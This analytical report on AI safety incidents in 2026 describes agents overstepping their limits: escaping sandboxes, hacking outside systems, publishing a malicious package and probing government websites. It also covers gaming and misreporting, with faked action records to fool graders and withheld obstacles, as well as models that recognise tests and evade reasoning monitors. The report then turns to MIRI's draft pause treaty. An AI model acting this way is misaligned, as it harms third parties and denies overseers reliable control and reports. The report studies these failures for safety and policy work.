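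For regulation, the timing matters more than any one of these signs. METR's 2025 warning about relying on tests before public release applies here because OpenAI never planned to release the experimental model. But a rule requiring tests before any internal use would have called for the same kind of evaluation in which the harm occurred. For some risks, then, containment and monitoring have to be in place before the first test, and probably before training with tools begins, since agents were already reaching the internet in May.

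### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In each, the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. A third, internal model broke into a company's web application but stopped when it realized the target was real. Anthropic later found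 a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

These incidents were less severe than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single agent, which didn't have to break out of anything and didn't try to hide what it had done. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation.

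In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, which they edited to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it carry on, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. The third model's decision to stop may also have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

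The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and admits it did not reconsider that choice quickly enough as models improved.

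Three organisations reported such cases within weeks, so carelessness at OpenAI does not fully explain them. But in every case the models were doing hacking exercises without their usual filters, so the cases provide little evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products.

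### Undetected, or not watched

One reading of the summer's events is that misalignment went undetected. The agents passed messages for two months before OpenAI understood what was happening, and Anthropic's audits missed the problem in Mythos 5.

OpenAI's agents hid remarkably little from people, though. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, but the ones that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated grader. Their plans were readable in the chain of thought. OpenAI already had monitors for this but had not run them on these evaluations. It says its present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody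 did on 27 June. Still, most of this looks like the social problem, in which people fail to look or act, rather than the technical problem of tests that cannot work.

The Mythos 5 incident is better evidence for the technical problem. Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors missed the incident when run on the transcript, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. Anthropic's real-time blocking monitors did catch the behaviour.

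A more hopeful reading is that the failures became visible while they were still survivable, so developers can learn from them. Christiano and Shlegeris expected this kind of warning, and researchers have already used it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to a greater degree than any of Anthropic's public models. This supports the idea that reward hacking in training is one cause, and gives developers something to fix. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%.

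A 30% rate does not solve the problem. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in real ones. OpenAI's first fix, in early July, lasted about two days.

I find the hopeful reading more convincing for these particular models, but it doesn't extend far beyond them. The agents were pursuing a good score on an exercise and made little effort to hide from people, so the incident did not test the harder case of a model that has longer-term aims and waits until it is safe to act on them. METR's investigation could not address that case. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had no access to the main model and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most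 of the transcripts. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents, if just as misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. One incident cannot establish whether more capable models will be just as misaligned. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that this warning "might be the last one we get". One reason to take that seriously is that the agents' attack on Hugging Face resulted from a misunderstanding of how OpenAI would grade them. If they had understood the grading, they could have submitted the flags they had calculated on the first night, and OpenAI might have recorded only excellent test scores.

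## A withheld model, and tests that models recognise

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported, following a story in the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI staff had seen warnings in the weeks before the July break-in and carried on, but this time they acted on test results they disliked, without any agreement with rival developers.

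### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", which means keeping to what the user has approved. The model would push ahead without asking permission, and at times it turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

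OpenAI assessed GPT-6.1 Astra with a new set of alignment tests, which it had introduced earlier in September with the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The tests included a simulation built on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI reported then that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra could finish harder tasks without human help but was worse at stopping to ask. The two may be linked, because training that rewards a model for finishing a task can also reward it for not stopping.

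OpenAI itself decided to withhold the model. Its researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the outcome to reporters, but press accounts don't identify the person or committee that had the final say. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), which suggests a narrow miss.

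This is better evidence of restraint than a few weeks' delay to a training run, because OpenAI gave up a more capable model that was almost ready to sell. But customers would have noticed its faults. Few people want to hand their work to an agent that lies about whether it did the job, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well as a safety reason. Christiano worried about the opposite case, a model that pleases its users but is dangerous. Gangwar (2026) also notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched three other GPT-6 models that same month, so it gave up less than it might have.

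### The halt to training and evaluation

Three days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it announced a halt to training its most capable models. The immediate cause was a separate escape on 20 September. An internal research model was answering questions in a training exercise that was supposed to send its web traffic to an offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups, which turn web addresses into network locations, and used it to reach a public chatbot.

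TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would catch it if it did. Only the second assumption was correct, and catching the model didn't help much without a working automatic shutdown.

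IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's incident report, which extends the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI would lift the halt after confirming that the gap was closed and attacking its own defences to look for others. It also abandoned training the model that had escaped and planned a new run. A narrower pause in August had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

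Including evaluation in the halt made sense after July, because the harm had occurred during an evaluation. But in a longer pause, developers would need to test models to learn whether it is safe to resume, so a halt that covers testing would also stop much of the work that could justify ending it. A pause agreement would need an exception for tests run inside containment that someone has already checked.

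OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 23 October, about four weeks after the announcement. It barred internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the new defences. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to pass messages between tasks that were meant to be isolated. The July incident began with this kind of message passing.

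The main losses from the halt were those four weeks and the abandoned run. Fortune (2026) reported that the new August controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, and that outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face attack at between $4 million and $15 million. Even if the 20% applied to all training, it would slow development only modestly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and at that rate a developer makes up 20% in about six weeks.

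OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Its pauses so far have not coincided with any other company's. In August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) described the two leading companies as publicly diverging, because OpenAI had slowed down while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had in fact stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. By 11 September, Sam Altman was talking to OpenAI staff about a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), but no joint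 pause followed.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is a milder form of the dishonesty that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions in that product but don't change the model itself.

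These results suggest that OpenAI decides whether to release a model by comparing its alignment with that of earlier models. It kept GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor, inside the company and released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well. Such a rule stops alignment from slipping but doesn't require it to improve as models become more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage with the same rate of bad behaviour.

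Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes two findings from the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make its scores harder to interpret. OpenAI may well have fixed what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model could also score better because it is better at noticing tests.

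A pass is weaker evidence of safety when it follows failed attempts. Suppose a model with a serious fault has a one in five chance of passing all the tests. If a developer tests three such models without removing the fault, the chance that at least one passes is 49%. Real developers do try to fix the faults they find, so the true chance should be lower, but it is hard to tell how much lower from the final pass alone.

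### Two figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's newest model shows even clearer signs of test recognition, which is when a model notices that it may be under evaluation. Two results from late 2026 are best read together.

The first comes from Anthropic's own tests. The company placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where they could reach credentials or files outside their permitted area, and counted the scenarios in which they used them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates as 39% for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, a more than twelvefold drop between the two Mythos models. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package in one of the summer's incidents, so the test targets a fault that Anthropic knew about.

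The UK's AISI put a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 through an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts against what its developers want. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure measures what the model suspected and does not directly show whether it behaved well. It includes passing thoughts as well as firm conclusions, and could miss cases where the model had the suspicion without expressing it.

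The two figures come from different tests, so they can't be combined to show that 96% of Anthropic's good results are fake. Nobody has shown that the model suspected it was being tested as often in Anthropic's sandbox as in AISI's evaluation. Anthropic did find that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

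The result for Opus 5.5 is somewhat reassuring. It behaved badly at almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although recent Claude models other than Mythos 5.2 voice suspicion of being tested less often. If suspicion explained most of the improvement, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse. The comparison is rough, since the two models differ in other ways and either could have suspected a test without saying so. Anthropic's training probably did reduce the behaviour, at least in scenarios like these. But newer models still often acted harmfully in Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, so a low rate in one kind of test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

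### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than about 0.3% of the time. The usual shortcut for this limit is to divide three by the number of trials.

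Now suppose that the model suspects a test in 96% of the trials, and that the developer cannot infer from its good behaviour in those trials how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Only 40 trials still count as evidence. Three divided by 40 is 7.5% (the exact formula gives 7.2%), so the same clean record is now consistent with a failure rate 25 times higher. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. If each did one task, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 90 failures, and 7.5% would mean 2,250.

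The calculation makes generous assumptions. It treats every trial as independent, but 1,000 variations on ten scenarios can provide little more evidence than ten trials. It also assumes that the grader catches every failure, that the 40 trials in which the model voiced no suspicion resemble real use, and that the model had no unstated suspicions in them. And it covers only agents working alone. In July, one agent's discovery spread to hundreds of others, causing many failures at once, which no series of single-agent trials would have predicted.

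One assumption makes the result too gloomy. Suspicion need not change behaviour at all. A driver who wonders whether there is a speed camera ahead may have been driving at the limit anyway. If suspicion makes no difference, all 1,000 trials count and the bound stays at 0.3%. In between, the bound depends on how much better the model behaves when it is suspicious:

| Effect of suspicion on the failure rate | Highest failure rate, when unsuspecting, that fits 1,000 clean trials |
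| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| Halves it | 0.6% |
| Cuts it tenfold | 2.2% |
| Cuts it a hundredfold | 6.0% |
| Prevents every failure | 7.5% |

The bound therefore rises slowly at first. A model that behaves somewhat better under observation, as most people do, is only a minor problem for testers. The problem is serious if the model behaves well only when it suspects a test, which Yudkowsky and Christiano expect of a capable system with its own goals.

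The evidence on where present models fall in the table is mixed. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, which suggests a place towards the top. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July suggests the opposite, since they spent days trying to fool a grader they expected. Models can even behave worse when they suspect a test. The newer Claude models acted harmfully in Anthropic's recreation when they took it for a simulation, so a test they recognised might overstate the danger.

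How the 7.5% bound applies to real use also depends on how often the model suspects that real tasks are tests. For a model that always behaves well when suspicious, up to 7.5% of real tasks could go wrong if it never suspects a test, and just under 4% if it is suspicious in half of them. If it is suspicious in 96% of real tasks, as it is in tests, the bound returns to 0.3%, because the model can't tell the two apart and behaves the same way in both. AISI's figure would be much more informative beside a matching one for ordinary work, because a high rate of suspicion in tests is most worrying when the model is rarely suspicious in real use.

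This offers little reassurance about the largest risks. A model trying to seize control would have to be right only once about whether it was being watched, and it could wait for strong evidence, such as access to something no tester would risk exposing. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure in which the model did not detect that it was being tested. If 96% of trials were unusable, the developer would have to run 7.5 million.

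A failed test doesn't have this weakness. If a model misbehaves even though it suspects it is being watched, that is fairly good evidence of a real problem, which is why OpenAI could act on GPT-6.1 Astra's results with some confidence. It is therefore reasonable to halt development after a bad test result, but a good result is a poor reason to resume.

### Monitorability

If tests before release reveal less, developers have to rely more on watching what models do. Monitorability is how well people, or AI systems working for them, can detect what a model is up to from its actions and written reasoning. Testers can measure it by giving a model a forbidden side task and counting how often a monitor notices.

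Monitorability is separate from alignment. A model could behave well for reasons nobody can see, or behave badly while explaining everything in plain words, as OpenAI's agents did in July. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI called the model that preceded GPT-6.1 Astra its most aligned to date, but that it was also harder to monitor. The article adds that a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what happens inside it. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that monitorability fell further in some tests.

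Alignment scores are also harder to trust when testers can no longer monitor a model's reasoning. Testers often read that reasoning to learn whether the model suspects a test. If the model stops writing down its suspicions, the measured rate of suspicion will fall and the tests will look more trustworthy, although the model may be just as suspicious. Developers who train models not to mention tests would run the same risk.

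*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts at AI developers, governments, charities and universities to assess how oversight may change. It divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use, and investigating after something goes wrong. These are partial substitutes, but all become harder if a model's reasoning can't be trusted. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident for this reason. OpenAI has since proposed making monitorability a condition for moving past a limit on capabilities.

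### More realistic tests

One response is to make tests that a model can't easily tell from real work. By July 2026 OpenAI had built evaluations from incidents that occurred while staff were using a long-running model internally. OpenAI had paused internal use of that model after finding that it could learn what an approval system failed to catch, and take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Such a model would pass a test that judged each action separately. OpenAI argues that evaluations should match the kinds of task a model does in practice and how long it spends on them.

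The simulation on more than 54,000 Codex tasks extends this idea, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on the new tests. The large number of tasks helps. Even if a model suspected it was being tested in 96% of 54,000 trials, 2,160 would remain, and no failures in those would put the failure rate below about 0.14%. The tasks also come from genuine work, which should make models suspicious less often.

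But tests drawn from ordinary work mostly contain ordinary temptations. They can show whether a model will exceed its permissions to finish some code, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, but not what it would do with a real chance to take over a data centre. Adding such a chance makes a test less believable, so the behaviour that matters most may be the hardest to test realistically.

### Examining a model's internal workings

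Researchers can also try to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, more often when it judged that it was being tested. They then added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it ran, a method known as steering. This made the model behave as if it were in real use, even when its instructions contained a clear sign of a test. They had derived the pattern from the model as it was before this training, so they didn't need examples of the behaviour they were trying to expose.

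If the method worked on frontier models, it would make trials useful where the model would otherwise suspect a test, and the number of useful trials in the example could rise from 40 back towards 1,000. The researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the habit themselves, but this is also the experiment's main limitation. Type hints are harmless, and the model had no reason to resist. If nobody had planted a model's habits, developers wouldn't know whether steering had removed its suspicion or only the outward signs of it. Steering can also disturb a model in other ways, so a model that behaves badly under steering might never do so in use.

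### Monitoring after release

Monitoring real use shows developers the behaviour they care about, whether or not the model suspects a test. It avoids the need to make a test realistic and covers far more tasks than any evaluation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after the summer's incidents and found nothing else as serious. For a rare failure that leaves a readable trace, that search is much stronger evidence than 1,000 trials.

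The weakness of monitoring is that it finds harm only after it has begun. The disclosures that preceded OpenAI's September halt concerned events from the summer. Condon reports that agents used developer keys they had found to access government data, and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online, though they apparently obtained nothing confidential. Transluce, an independent evaluator, reported that agents which appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. In Australia, according to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities did not hear about it until September.

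A developer can shelve one model and release the next within seven weeks. If governments used incidents in real use to trigger a halt, a three-month delay like the one in Australia could let a newer model reach the public before anyone outside the company knew what the old one had done. Governments would need to require developers to report incidents within days, and they would need some way to find incidents that a company had missed.

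## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

MIRI has drafted an agreement that would stop frontier development without first requiring a bad test result or an incident report. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, and is the most detailed proposal for a full pause so far. A conference version with the same title was published in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

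The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so in practice the draft relies on limits on training, chips and research. It treats anyone who breaks the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their intent.

### Who would run it

The United States and China would lead the coalition because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to have enough influence to bring in nearly every other state. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a special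 arrangement, which they suggest modeling on its nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips, review training runs and adjust the detailed rules, subject to a veto by either country. The technical body's director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

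MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a fifteen-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, which would decide mostly by majority. The United States and China would probably accept the smaller council more readily. Its serious weakness is that a short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory, and presumably also a formal finding that it had broken the rules. Under the earlier version, a majority could have overruled that country.

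### The limits on training and chips

The draft sets three limits on training compute. The table shows how long Nvidia's H100 chips would take to reach each limit, assuming they run at half their theoretical speed.

| Limit | What happens above it | Time with 16 chips | Time with 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP | The operator needs approval and must accept monitoring | 7.3 days | Under 2 minutes |
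| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training, including any further training of older models | 73 days | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | 2 years | Under 3 hours |

MIRI set the highest limit well below the frontier. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right response is to brake.

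MIRI admits that its threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a bet that this is too little compute to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement starts. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, and perhaps much faster. MIRI imagined the agreement starting one to two years after it wrote the draft. After two years of threefold improvement, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run nine times as large that used the older algorithms.

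The separate limit on post-training restricts how much companies could improve their existing models. The draft sets no general limit on how long a model may compute while answering, so companies could still improve performance by letting models compute for longer.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but a small cluster might have to move to a bigger site, with its owner connecting remotely. Factories could continue to make AI chips if inspectors could track every one, and the council could cap annual production.

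### A small run and a frontier run

Suppose a university lab has exactly 16 H100s, which MIRI's *Summary* describes as about the size of cluster a well-funded lab owns. The lab trains a small language model for five days, using standard methods and about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the draft agreement, the lab doesn't have to report the run or get approval for it, and the cluster is just small enough that the lab doesn't have to move it.

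If the lab trains for ten days instead of five, it uses about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP and crosses the first limit. Before the run starts, the lab's government must report it to the technical body, with the training code and an estimate of the compute, and give the body's staff supervised access to the data. The lab may use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must come to the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The technical body could make approval the default for safe categories such as medical technology, but without many inspectors the rule might work as a ban. The earlier draft was more lenient because it let a run go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days.

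Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest that Epoch AI knows of. The run would be 500 times the agreement's highest limit, so the company could not start it. With 100,000 H100s, it would take about 58 days and pass the limit within three hours. If the company were already training when the agreement took effect, it would have to stop, and its government would have to report the run. Some 2026 models may have used more compute, but the same rules would apply. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, or 100 times the limit, by the start of 2027.

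The company must also declare its cluster, accept monitoring and give 14 days' notice before it moves any chips. It may continue to sell access to its existing models and may train them further, but only up to 10^23 FLOP, and it needs the inspectors' approval for anything above 10^22. The draft doesn't specify whether several small runs on the same model count as one. A real agreement would have to specify this, because the company could complete dozens of such runs in a day.

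### The ban on research

A limit on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. Today the university's 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, in four years the same chips could get the same result in about nine days. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind current language models, which on its own cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

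The draft therefore also restricts research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, spreading training across many small sites that inspectors would miss, and improving AI chips or their manufacture. The technical body would decide which projects may continue under supervision and which must stop. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

These rules apply at any scale. The university could train its small model by standard methods but could not use the same chips to look for a far more efficient way of training general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it could work here because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

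Deciding which research to ban may be harder than finding the people who do it. A cheaper way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one, and alignment researchers who learn how models acquire their abilities may also learn how to improve them. The draft leaves these cases to a committee, so the ban's scope would depend largely on who the committee's members are.

### What people could still do with AI

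Most people would notice little at first, because they could keep using chatbots, coding tools and other services based on models that predate the agreement, including models trained with far more computation than the new limits allow. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Anyone can download some of these, so a ban on using them would be impossible to enforce. Researchers could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs, modelling the climate or driving cars, and the technical body could let some of these projects exceed the training limits. But if inspectors could not establish what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

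### Violators and states that stay out

A government that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, and the other would have five days to give one. The council could then require closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions.

If those measures failed, or if there was no time for them, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The member would need credible evidence and could use no more force than necessary. It would also have to explain itself publicly and stop once the threat was over. It would not need prior permission, but the council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

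Scher and colleagues argue that a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But the United States and China have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not, so each would probably hesitate to bomb the other's data centres whatever they had signed. The threat is more believable against weaker states, but the low limit is a problem there because a country could become a lawful target over a training run smaller than the one used for a model that anyone can download.

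States that stayed out would face the same threat. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, a category that includes many ordinary processors. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. The authors hope access to hardware will persuade most states to join. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

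### The 2023 compute cap

An earlier proposal, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also set its limit at 10^24 FLOP. It drafted a moratorium on systems above that cap and required safeguards such as outside audits above 10^21 FLOP. It was stricter than MIRI's draft on existing AI, because it also banned the possession and use of systems above the cap, which would have outlawed GPT-4, then about half a year old. In most other respects it was weaker. It did not ban research, and it relied on yearly reviews to lower the limits as algorithms improved. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and commit only to negotiating in good faith to create an agency that would check those reports. A state could leave after six months without giving up any hardware. MIRI's draft fills in most of what Miotti left for later. Unlike MIRI's fifteen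 articles, however, Miotti's treaty tasked the future agency with learning how to control powerful AI, and let it lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

### How the pause would end

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, but only in their commentary. They would want alignment researchers to have been solving problems for years, experts to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. The agreement itself has no end date. Members would review it every three years, and the council can amend it by consensus, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt indefinitely by refusing to amend it.

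People who would rather slow AI development than stop it object that this is not an adequate exit plan. One proposal for slowing it, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040. The critics worry most that during the halt, a ban on AI research would also slow alignment research and leave researchers without stronger models to study or use in their work. The halt might also end for reasons unrelated to safety, such as an election. Developers could then rush through the remaining steps, with about as much danger as before.

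Defenders reply that the council could approve further development once somebody produces a credible safety case, and that researchers who needed extra compute could ask for it. They see little point in fixing the details now, because people will know much more by then. The critics answer that once the council starts approving stronger models, the halt becomes the controlled slowdown they wanted in the first place.

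Scher and colleagues also reject the hope that AI could do the alignment work after a short pause, for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky and Soares. They want an agreement that could last for decades because leaders can always shorten it.

The council could decide when to end the pause, as the draft's defenders say, but it would need evidence, and the draft makes nobody responsible for producing it. None of the technical body's seven divisions does alignment research. The earlier draft invited governments to help fund that research, but the later one dropped the invitation. A funded research programme with its own share of monitored chips would answer much of the objection, and it would not require changing the limits on everyone else.

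### The authors' own doubts

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it immediately. But they cautioned that more capable AI or new ways of building it could weaken the plan, and that the political will to adopt it did not exist. They repeated this assessment, including both reservations, in July 2026.

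The first reservation matters more now than when MIRI wrote the draft. MIRI let existing models continue to run because, as of August 2025, ordinary use of them did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. It warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would have to control what models do as well as how developers train them, which would be much more intrusive. A year later, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering. A pause that began now would probably need those controls, because otherwise the agents could continue the forbidden research on permitted chips.

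For the second, the paper suggests building up to the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then exchange information about their most powerful systems and warn each other of large training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. This is closer to how countries have reached arms control agreements, but it is slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then within six years a training run of 10^24 FLOP will match the largest run that Epoch AI knows of today.

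## Checking compliance with a pause

The limits in MIRI's draft would restrain a rival only if the other members could tell whether it was complying. Governments would need to know where the AI chips are, what the known chips are doing, and whether anyone is secretly working on better algorithms. They could start locating chips almost at once. Checking what a chip is doing depends mostly on devices that researchers have only begun to build. Secret work on algorithms is the hardest to detect because it needs little equipment.

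*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually be confident that others were complying, but they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. A pause that began in the next year or two would therefore depend heavily on the three non-technical layers.

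### Where the chips are

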